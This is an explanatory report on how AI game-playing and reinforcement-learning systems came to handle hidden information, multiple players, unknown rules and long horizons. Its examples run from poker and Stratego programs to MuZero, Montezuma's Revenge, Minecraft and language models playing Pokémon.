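The lock has only one goal, so an agent could memorise the answer, but an agent that can achieve many goals needs to know more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. More precisely, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities T(s, a, s′), which they call a world model.

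The theorem assumes a finite, fully visible environment whose rules don't change and in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent doesn't randomise. For any goal with up to n parts in sequence, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the reconstructed probability is off by at most

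√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an event with probability one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and at most 0.03 when n is 501.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a dishwasher button works 70% of the time. The agent can aim to press it 50 times with either at most k successes or more than k successes, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It will switch near k = 35, which reveals that the button works about 70% of the time.

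A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. World models become necessary only when goals have several steps. So if an agent can handle many long tasks and nobody told it the rules, it must have learned them. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat long horizons and unknown rules as unrelated obstacles.

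The theorem requires that the agent never do much worse than the best possible, but real agents fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested an agent with such failures in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and could still recover the environment's rules with a small average error. The error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The theorem does not establish how much practice the agent needs or whether it uses its model of the environment to plan. It also allows the agent to be ignorant of rare events.

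*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to environments the agent can only partly observe. The result now requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would reveal nothing.

The extension to hidden information is weaker than it appears, because the goals refer to the true state of the environment and an agent can achieve one without noticing. In the proof, the agent only has to choose the better bet on its first move and can then act at random, since taking a long time carries no penalty. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The theorem therefore offers little guidance about tasks like finding a leak behind a wall,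 where the agent has to use what it can see to work out what is hidden.

### Why worst cases make weak forecasts

Programs have played poker and StarCraft at expert level. Coulombe and Lynch also note that an AI system reached human level at a limited version of Dota 2, a team video game with hidden information, without using the game's text or voice chat. These successes differ from what a forecaster might conclude from the complexity results, which is that machines would master visible problems first, hidden ones much later and team games with hidden moves never.

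One reason for the mismatch is that real problems have structure that the worst cases lack. Laidlaw and colleagues measured this on 155 problems from standard benchmarks, including 67 based on Atari games. They tested PPO, a popular algorithm for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. PPO found the best policy within five million steps on 95 of the problems. Earlier theoretical bounds were poor predictors of which ones it would solve.

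A much cruder test did better. It checks whether the best possible policy is to always choose the action with the highest average score when every later action is random. This was true of 104 of the problems. PPO solved 77% of these, but only 29% of the rest.

This led the researchers to define the effective horizon, which combines how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively with how many random continuations it must try before the right action stands out. The effective horizon is far shorter than the full horizon for most of the benchmark problems, but not for the hintless combination lock, because random continuations almost never open it. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), found that the same idea helps explain success when outcomes are random.

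These benchmarks are not a random sample of the world's problems. Most come from games, whose designers usually give players some sign of progress, and researchers have little use for a benchmark that no algorithm could learn. Some real tasks may be more like the lock. For example, a drug developer may make hundreds of choices over several years before finding out whether a treatment works.

Another reason is that useful systems don't need perfect policies. Kaelbling and colleagues obtained a very good solution to a robot navigation problem with 89 states with approximations, although their exact method struggled with more than 15. Later approximate methods handled problems with millions of states.

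Demanding less of a solution can also make a problem easier in theory. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers finite-horizon POMDPs in which the agent may use only policies with a short description. Finding the best such policy belongs to a complexity class inside PSPACE that theorists believe is smaller, although no efficient algorithm is known for the hardest problems in that class.

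A problem's size can also matter more than its class. An MDP is solvable in time polynomial in the number of its states, but that number may be enormous. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows about 10¹⁷² arrangements, although not all are legal. The tiger problem belongs to a harder class, but it has only two states and a person can solve it by hand.

The way a problem is written down also affects how hard it is. The rules of Go fit on a page, but a table of all its positions would be too large to store. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* shows that either hidden information or a very compact description can make it provably impossible to compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. A large enough problem can therefore be intractable even when no information is hidden.

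### Harder problems and wider uses

The difficulty of a problem is a poor guide to how many tasks its solution makes possible. Russell's remark about a thousandfold gain concerned the range of things AI systems can do, whereas complexity classes measure how hard problems are. Lengthening the combination lock from 20 presses to 30 makes it about a thousand times harder to solve, but solving it opens only one more lock. The rule for updating beliefs can be written in one line, yet Kaelbling and colleagues list robot navigation, factory control, oil exploration and transport logistics among the problems that fit their model.

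The gain from removing one assumption may not appear until another is removed, because removals can compound. A household robot that learns to track what is behind closed cupboard doors may seem no more useful until it can also grip the plates, and then many chores may become possible at once.

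## How did game programs come to cope with hidden information and other players?

Games provide the longest record of AI systems learning to work without simplifying assumptions. Programs first beat champions at board games where players can see the whole position, and researchers then moved on to games with hidden cards and more players. The other agents in these games can be a single opponent whose losses are the program's gains, several rivals, or people whose cooperation the program needs.

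### Board games and dice

In 1994, the checkers program Chinook became the first program to win a world championship title against humans in any game. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. All three chose their moves by searching a tree of possible continuations.

Suppose a program can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent has one reply that leaves the program 5 points ahead and another that leaves it 3 behind. After B, the replies leave the program 1 point ahead or level. The opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the program, so A is worth −3 and B is worth 0, and the program should play B.

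Chess and Go have too many lines of play for a program to follow them all to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and uses an evaluation function to estimate who is winning. Deep Blue's engineers designed much of its evaluation function by hand. AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions with a neural network, trained on self-play, that estimated the chance of winning. A second network, trained on human games, suggested promising moves.

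Backgammon adds chance, which a program can handle by averaging the values of the 21 different throws before each roll, weighted by their probabilities. BKG 9.8, which Hans Berliner wrote at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the world champion Luigi Villa 7–1 in 1979, although Berliner admitted that the dice had favoured it. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, which learned to evaluate positions by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself and came close to the best human players.

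Dice make the game tree wider, but the same method still works because both players see every roll. The value of a poker position, unlike that of a backgammon position, depends on how the players reached it.

### Why ordinary search fails when cards are hidden

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret. Suppose a program moves first, looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will play the best strategy, which is to choose each gesture a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have an average value of zero, so nothing in the calculation rules out playing rock every time. But an opponent who noticed this habit would switch to paper, and rock would then be worth −1.

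Bluffing works the same way. Suppose the pot holds $1 and a player is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The player may bet another dollar, and the opponent must then call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot).

- If the player never bluffs, the opponent should fold whenever the player bets. The player wins $1 with good hands and nothing with bad ones, an average of 50 cents.
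- If the player bets every time, the opponent should always call. The player wins $2 with good hands and loses $1 with bad ones, which is also an average of 50 cents.
- If the player bluffs with half of the bad hands, the average is 75 cents whether the opponent calls or folds.

A bluff is profitable only when it is rare. To decide how to play its cards, a program must also work out how it would have played other cards, because the opponent has to consider every hand the program might hold.

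The usual goal in such games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is especially useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in these games can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the rules favour neither side or the players alternate seats.

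### Learning from regret

Poker programs find equilibria by tracking regret, which is what an alternative action would have earned minus what the chosen action earned. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain the basic procedure, regret matching, using rock-paper-scissors.

A player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses $1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won $1, so its regret is 2. In the next round, the player chooses each gesture with a probability proportional to its regret, so the probability is 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors.

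If the player draws scissors and the opponent plays rock, the player loses another dollar. This round adds a regret of 1 for rock and 2 for paper, bringing the totals to 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors. The probabilities of playing each in the next round are then 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

An opponent who knew the procedure could predict and exploit these swings, so a program shouldn't use it directly against people. But it is useful in self-play. When two copies of a program use regret matching in a two-player zero-sum game, each copy's strategy is erratic from round to round, but its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, that average approaches playing each gesture one third of the time.

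A hand of poker contains a series of decisions, which requires an extension called counterfactual regret minimisation. Zinkevich, Piccione and colleagues introduced it at the University of Alberta in 2007. In outline, it works like this:

1. The program groups together situations that a player can't tell apart, such as holding two queens after a raise, whatever the opponent has. It stores a running total of regret for every action in each group.
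2. It plays both sides of a hand, favouring actions with high regret.
3. It goes back over the decisions and calculates how well each alternative would have done on average. It can do this because it knows both sides' strategies.
4. It adds the differences to the totals. Each difference counts in proportion to the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices would have led to that decision if the player had been trying to reach it, which is why the regret is "counterfactual".
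5. It repeats the process many times and keeps the average strategy.

In 2015 the Alberta group used a faster version to produce Cepheus, a program for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) calls the game "essentially" solved, meaning that an opponent who knew the program's weaknesses could play 61 million hands without a mistake (200 an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years) and still not have enough evidence to show with 95% confidence that the program's strategy was less than perfect.

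The variant of poker that the program Polaris played has fewer possible states than checkers, yet programs took much longer to master it. Polaris won the first meaningful match by a program against poker professionals seventeen years after Chinook's first win against the checkers champion Marion Tinsley.

### No-limit poker against one opponent

In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, which raises the number of decision points for two players from about 10¹⁴ to more than 10¹⁶⁰. Programs at first coped by solving a smaller game that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that four leading programs of this kind could each lose more than 3 big blinds (the forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand to an opponent designed to exploit them. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand,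 and professionals consider a win rate of 0.05 sizable.

The poker program DeepStack brought back search by changing the evaluation function. Its neural network takes the pot, the visible cards and the probability of every hand each player might hold, rather than a single position, and returns a value for every possible hand. DeepStack can then look a few actions ahead, solve that small piece of the game by regret minimisation, and start again at its next turn.

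DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016 and won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand. Only eleven professionals finished the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked for, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. However, Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game.

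In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker over twenty days against four specialists, who were competing for shares of $200,000. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand and beat each player individually. Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then worked out a more detailed one when play reached a later stage. The detailed strategy was meant to leave the opponent no better off with any hand than under the rough one. Overnight, Libratus computed responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often but the rough strategy did not cover.

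These matches kept a simplification by starting both players with 20,000 chips in every hand, so the result of one hand had no effect on the next. A tournament player who is running out of chips has to plan beyond the current hand.

### Stratego

Methods that track every possible hand work for hold'em because a player can have only 1,326 two-card hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and a piece's identity usually stays hidden until it fights.

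*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that used no search. In games like Stratego, ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors and back. DeepNash adjusted the rewards to discourage large departures from a reference strategy, which made learning converge. It then adopted the result as the new reference and repeated the process. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the Gravon games site and reached third place, an expert level but not a superhuman one.

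Ataraxos passed the best human player three years later. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports its match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more major titles than any other player. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, even though Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and the program did not adapt to him. It also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

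Ataraxos searches before each move. One neural network generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, and another plays out each candidate move from the resulting positions, looking up to 40 moves ahead. The program averages the results and shifts its probabilities towards the better moves, as if it were doing one more step of training. It does not have to list every possible arrangement, so the amount of hidden information matters much less than it did for the poker programs.

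The network that guesses hidden pieces learned from self-play games in which the simulator could reveal what those pieces were. Ataraxos therefore relied on full observability in training, though not in its matches. It also relied on a simulator that could run millions of board updates a second. Sokota and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Companies negotiating a takeover have no such simulator, and they may never learn what the other side was hiding.

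### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Video games combine hidden information with fast action and far more decisions. In Dota 2, two teams of five players control characters called heroes and try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none in April 2019.

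OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although that figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

OpenAI Five kept several simplifications:

- The teams could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once.
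- Hand-written rules decided which items to buy and controlled the courier that delivers them.
- The program received lists of data instead of pixels. It could take in all the visible information at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it.
- It could act 7.5 times a second.

The program did not have to work with unfamiliar teammates either. Copies of the same network controlled the team's heroes and received almost the same information, so the team was in effect a single player.

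AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how much the interface can matter. An early version, which could observe all its visible territory at once, beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches that DeepMind revealed in January 2019. A newer version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, lost a live game to one of the two professionals. By October 2019, a version with a camera and a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds had reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races, above 99.8% of ranked players. It still received lists of units instead of raw pixels, and it began its training by imitating human games.

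The Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs lacked the guarantee that comes with an equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people had learned to beat both programs as they gained experience against them, and suggested the missing guarantee as a possible reason. A single win over a champion is therefore weaker evidence of a program's strength than a win in a long series, where the human has time to adapt.

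### Several rivals

An equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who follows it when there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each choose an equilibrium independently and take their own place in it, they will probably not be evenly spaced, and one may be squeezed between the other two despite following an equilibrium strategy.

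In a game with several rivals, two can gain at the expense of a third, or a weak player's mistakes can decide which of the others wins. There is no agreed definition of the best strategy for such games, so Brown and Sandholm set a practical goal for six-player no-limit hold'em, to beat elite professionals consistently.

The poker program Pluribus learned through self-play with counterfactual regret minimisation, even though the method's guarantee of finding an equilibrium no longer applied. During a match, it searched a limited distance ahead and assumed that each player could then continue in any of four ways: following the original plan, or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided strategy, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, does badly in this search because opponents can choose a continuation that exploits it. Pluribus also worked out what it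 would do with every hand it might hold before playing the one it had.

In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of thirteen. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15, although the result against Ferguson alone was not statistically significant.

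This is good evidence, but less decisive than that for Libratus, which won by a larger margin over twelve times as many hands. Poker also suits the method because the rules forbid players from forming alliances. The copies of Pluribus did not know whom they were playing, so they couldn't deliberately gang up on the human. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about games in which making and breaking alliances is the main skill.

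### Partners and negotiators

Cooperation creates a different problem. Neller and Lanctot describe Monica and Gary, who are choosing between a film and a football match. If they both go to the film, Monica gets 2 points and Gary gets 1. If they both go to the match, the scores are reversed. If they go to different places, neither gets anything. Going to the film together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the match together. Although they are not opponents, they can still end up in different places, because knowing all the equilibria does not tell either of them which one the other expects.

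Self-play hides the difficulty of cooperating with unfamiliar partners because a program's partner is a copy of itself. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Two copies of a program that learn together can invent a private code in which, for example, a hint about red cards means that the partner should discard the oldest card. The code stops working when either copy plays with a partner who hasn't learned it.

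Hu and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Programs that scored about 24 out of 25 points with the partners they had trained with scored only about 2.5 with programs from separate training runs of the same method. The researchers then randomly relabelled the colours during training, which prevents codes that depend on a particular colour. This and another change to the training raised scores between separately trained programs to about 22. The improved programs averaged about 16 points with human partners, compared with about 9 for the originals.

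The method behind Ataraxos has since set new Hanabi records in games with two to five players. Such records usually measure how well programs play with partners they trained with. Scores with partners they did not train with are more useful for forecasting progress in household robots or office assistants.

Bridge has a similar gap. In 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals. The contest left out the bidding, in which partners describe their hands to each other in a limited code, and every contestant played the declarer's side alone against the same computer defenders. NooK showed great skill at playing with hidden cards, but the contest didn't test cooperation between partners.

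Diplomacy tests negotiation more directly. Seven players compete for control of Europe, make private deals and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Promises aren't binding, but nobody gets far without support from others. A program trained only against itself may learn expectations that people don't share, so Meta's program Cicero (2022) relied heavily on records of human games. It used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do, chose a plan for itself and its partners, and had a language model write messages that fitted the plan.

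Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It is less clear how much negotiating contributed to these results. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran another two dozen games between Cicero and people. The researchers found that Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had difficulty with persuasion and deception, and concluded that it relied mainly on strategy.

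Programs now do best against a single opponent in a zero-sum game, even when an enormous amount is hidden, as long as they can practise in a simulator. Six-player poker shows that similar methods can beat several rivals who aren't allowed to cooperate. Dealing with unfamiliar partners and negotiators is the case these specialised programs have come least close to solving, and it is also the most common in ordinary work. A forecaster should record each case separately, or the victories at poker and Stratego will make AI systems look more socially capable than they are.

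### Language models at the card table

Most of the programs described so far play only one game or need separate training for each. A language model can join a game after reading the rules, and it can talk to the other players. It could be a better partner for strangers because it has learned many human conventions from human language. However, language models have played worse than the specialized programs.

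*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, a 2026 conference paper, found that language models could not compete with traditional poker algorithms. The models relied on rules of thumb, got facts about the game wrong and sometimes chose actions that did not match their reasoning. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes similar weaknesses among nine chatbots that played each other for five days. OpenAI's o3 won by being the most consistent, but most models had trouble with bluffing, table position and basic arithmetic.

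Meanwhile, specialist programs have continued to improve. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues report that the poker program GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by about 0.194 big blinds per hand. They have made it publicly available as a fixed opponent for testing other systems, including language models.

A fixed opponent is useful because most contests between language models only rank them against each other. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* benchmark, for example, 17 models play 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table, and a model can finish first without being good by human standards.

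The same limitation affects results in social deduction games, where players must work out who is lying. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced contests in poker and Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly work against the group and the rest try to identify them through discussion. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking on the platform. *MindGames* (2026) describes a competition that uses several games to test how well language models infer what others believe and predict what they will do.

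These tests used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may play considerably better. A model that can run code could call a poker solver and gain much of its strength. A similar tool would be harder to provide for Werewolf or Diplomacy, where the right move depends on what particular people will believe.

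## How did game programs come to cope with unknown rules and long horizons?

Go is also simpler than ordinary life because its rules are known from the start and its games are short. An agent can learn unknown rules by playing the same game millions of times, or it can work them out in one sitting, as people do with a new puzzle. By 2019, game programs that learned through repeated play were superhuman at board games and most Atari games. Programs did not match people at working out rules in one sitting until 2026, in puzzle games that last a few minutes.

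### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo began by learning from about 30 million positions in human games. Its programmers also built in some knowledge of Go, such as how to tell whether a threatened stone could escape capture. Over the next four years, DeepMind released three successors, each using less of this help than the one before.

| Program | Human games | Knowledge of Go | Rules available during search |
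|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | No | A little | Yes |
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero (November 2019) | No | No | No |

AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It still used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, so every position could serve as eight training examples. AlphaZero dropped this trick, which fails in chess because pawns move in only one direction. It learned chess, shogi and Go separately, but with the same method.

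AlphaZero still looked ahead with a perfect simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three things it got from the rules during search: the position that follows each move, the moves that are legal there, and whether the game is over. The paper's program, MuZero, learned a substitute for all three. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

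Only this last step removed an assumption about the task. The human games and the knowledge of Go helped in training, but removing them left the game just as visible and predictable.

### How MuZero plans without the rules

MuZero has three connected parts, which it learns together:

- The representation function, h, turns recent board positions or screen images into a list of numbers called a hidden state: s⁰ = h(observations).
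- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: (r¹, s¹) = g(s⁰, a¹).
- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow: (p¹, v¹) = f(s¹).

Suppose MuZero is playing Ms. Pac-Man and has to choose between left and right. It applies g twice along each route. On the left, it predicts rewards of 10 and 10, followed by a position worth 40. On the right, it predicts rewards of 0 and 50, followed by a position worth 30. With a discount factor of 0.997 per step, the routes are worth

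left: 10 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 40 ≈ 59.7

right: 0 + 0.997 × 50 + 0.997² × 30 ≈ 79.7,

so it prefers to go right. In practice it looks ahead many times before each move, 800 times in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each look-ahead favours actions that have done well so far or that MuZero has rarely tried.

MuZero trains the three functions on stretches of games it has already played, feeding five real actions into g, one after another. It adjusts the functions to make the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match the later results, and the suggested actions match those the search ranked highest. Searching usually finds better moves than a first guess does, so the suggestions improve, which in turn improves the search.

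MuZero can ignore a detail such as the colour of a wall if it never affects the score, because its hidden state does not have to look like a board or a screen. Earlier programs often tried to predict every pixel, which wasted effort on details that did not matter.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how good the learned rules were by giving MuZero longer to search. In Go, it played as well as a search that used the true rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches it had trained with. In Atari games, its scores stopped improving after about 100 look-aheads per move. The researchers suspect its model of these games was less accurate.

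### What MuZero was still given

The true rules still governed every practice game, but MuZero had no access to them while planning a move. Once it made a move, the real game applied the rules and returned the resulting position. The game also provided the score or the final outcome, along with the legal moves in the current position. MuZero had to learn which moves would be legal in later positions.

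Other assumptions remained. The board games were fully visible, and MuZero's model treated every action as having a single outcome. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games like poker. Most importantly, MuZero could play as many practice games as it needed and start afresh after every mistake, whereas a robot learning to handle glass would break many glasses. MuZero's training in each board game drew about two billion examples from its own play.

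MuZero therefore removed the assumption of known rules at a superhuman level, but only for games that a computer could run millions of times.

### Atari games

Researchers usually test programs on a set of 57 games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. These games test how a program copes with unknown rules more directly than Go does, because the program receives the screen and the score and has to discover what the joystick does. DeepMind's DQN, introduced in 2013, learned by trial and error without planning ahead. In a 2015 test on 49 games, it used the same design and settings for every game and reached at least 75% of a professional game tester's score on 29 of them.

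Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero's median score across the 57 games was 2,041%, but its training used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The human testers in DQN's 2015 trial had practised each game for about two hours. A more data-efficient version of MuZero scored 731% with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

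The median also doesn't show MuZero's failures, which came mostly in games with distant rewards. MuZero made one decision every four frames, so 333 decisions took about 22 seconds. With its discount factor of 0.997, a reward that far away counted only about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Agent57, which DeepMind announced in March 2020, was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It gave itself bonus points for reaching unfamiliar situations. A separate controller learned how much weight to give these bonuses and how far ahead to value rewards, since a cautious, short-sighted player does well in some games and badly in others. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or more than forty years of play, to beat the benchmark in every game. In 2022, another DeepMind program, MEME, did the same with 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

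### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge was the best-known of the difficult Atari games because it resembles the combination lock. The player guides an explorer through an underground temple. In the first room, the explorer has to climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key, and the score stays at zero until the explorer gets it. A program that presses buttons at random nearly always dies before reaching the key, without any sign of which moves were right. DQN and MuZero both scored zero, while human testers scored more than 4,000.

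Bonuses for novelty give a program signs of progress that the game itself does not provide. In 2016, a DeepMind program that received bonuses for reaching rarely seen screens explored 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level.

Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber introduced in 2019, made much faster progress by saving the game:

1. It shrinks each screen to a small, coarse image and keeps one saved game for each image that looks different.
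2. It picks a saved game, favouring those it has seldom explored from, and loads it.
3. It plays random moves from there and saves any new situations it reaches.
4. After many repetitions, it trains a neural network to imitate the best routes, so that the network can play from the beginning without saved games.

Saving the game breaks a long task into short ones. Suppose a temple has ten stages and random play gets through each stage once in 1,000 tries. The chance of passing all ten in one run is 1 in 10³⁰. A program that saves after each stage needs about 10,000 tries in total.

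Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points at Montezuma's Revenge, and more than 650,000 when the researchers also had it track details such as the explorer's location and keys. But it dealt with the long horizon by relying more heavily on free resets. Ordinary free resets return the world to its starting point, while Go-Explore could return to any moment it had ever reached, which nobody can do in a kitchen. A later version, published in *Nature* in 2021, could learn to play its way back to a promising spot instead of loading a saved game, although it still started a new game after every attempt.

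A forecaster who recorded only the score would have concluded that the long-horizon problem was solved. The fourth step does produce a network that plays long games without resets in the final test, but the whole search for a solution depended on the assumption that resets were available.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft combines a long horizon with hidden information. The player sees a landscape of blocks in first person, and every new world is different. To get a diamond, the player must cut wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a stone pickaxe, smelt iron for an iron one, and then find a diamond deep underground. Proficient players often take twenty minutes or more to make diamond tools.

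In 2022 OpenAI trained a program to make diamond tools in Minecraft, but it had first learned from about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Toronto introduced DreamerV3 in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in April 2025. It was the first program to collect diamonds from scratch without human examples. The same settings also worked on more than 150 other tasks.

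Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts what its actions will lead to. But while MuZero searches through its model before every move, DreamerV3 uses its model in training to generate sequences of 15 steps, and learns from them which actions turn out well. It can then act without searching. DreamerV3's model also carries information forward from earlier images, which helps it deal with things that are out of sight.

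The researchers made the diamond task easier in several ways:

- The program earned a point for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the first diamond. These points worked like the display on the combination lock.
- Blocks broke faster than usual, because a program that is still experimenting rarely holds a button down for long enough.
- The program could craft an item with a single command, whereas a person has to arrange the ingredients on screen.
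- A new world began after half an hour or when the character died.

DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at Minecraft's 20 steps a second. It removed the assumption of full visibility and coped with games of up to 36,000 steps, but it could start again many times and received frequent signs of progress.

Dreamer 4, its successor from September 2025, never practised in the real game. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised in its own simulation of Minecraft. Because it used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, reaching a diamond took more than 20,000 actions, and it succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. That rate is low, but Dreamer 4 removed one of the hardest assumptions to give up, unlimited practice in the real environment. It did so by going back to human examples, which were the first thing AlphaGo Zero had dropped.

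### Language models on long games

A language model's training data usually covers well-known games. For Pokémon, it includes guides, and the model can list which creatures are weak against water. The game is still hard for the model because it must keep working toward its goal for thousands of moves.

In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. Its harness was fairly simple and supplied screenshots, some information from the game's memory and a place to keep notes. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with more help from a harness built by an independent engineer. This harness gave the model a text map of the places it had explored, marked where it could walk, and provided helper programs for planning routes and solving boulder puzzles. The first run took 813 hours, and the engineer changed the harness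 during it. A second run with a fixed version took about 406 hours, compared with around 30 for a typical person.

OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025 in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for the earlier o3. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Pokémon lets a player who loses a battle continue, but in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, death is permanent. NetHack's dungeon also changes every game, and winning takes tens of thousands of turns. In a 2021 contest, hand-written programs beat those that had learned with neural networks, and none came near winning the game. In late 2024, the best language model on the BALROG benchmark got about 1.5% of the way through. The models tested are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what AI systems can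 do in late 2026.

### Hidden rules in one sitting

Researchers who want to test whether a model can discover rules have to invent games that it has not read about. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built three for *UltraHorizon*. In one, the agent walks around a ten-by-ten grid on which five letters have hidden effects. For example, when the agent steps on an A, it gains two points if its step count is divisible by three and loses one point otherwise. The agent can take notes, run code and restart up to twenty times before it has to state the rules. People scored higher than all five 2025 models in the study.

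The researchers also varied the number of letters. The score of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, fell from 34.4% of the available points with one hidden rule to 5.62% with five. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness was the length of the task, not the difficulty of each rule. But GLM-4.5 may simply have been poor at finding rules. It found about the same number however many there were, since 34.4% of one rule is 0.34 rules and 5.62% of five is 0.28.

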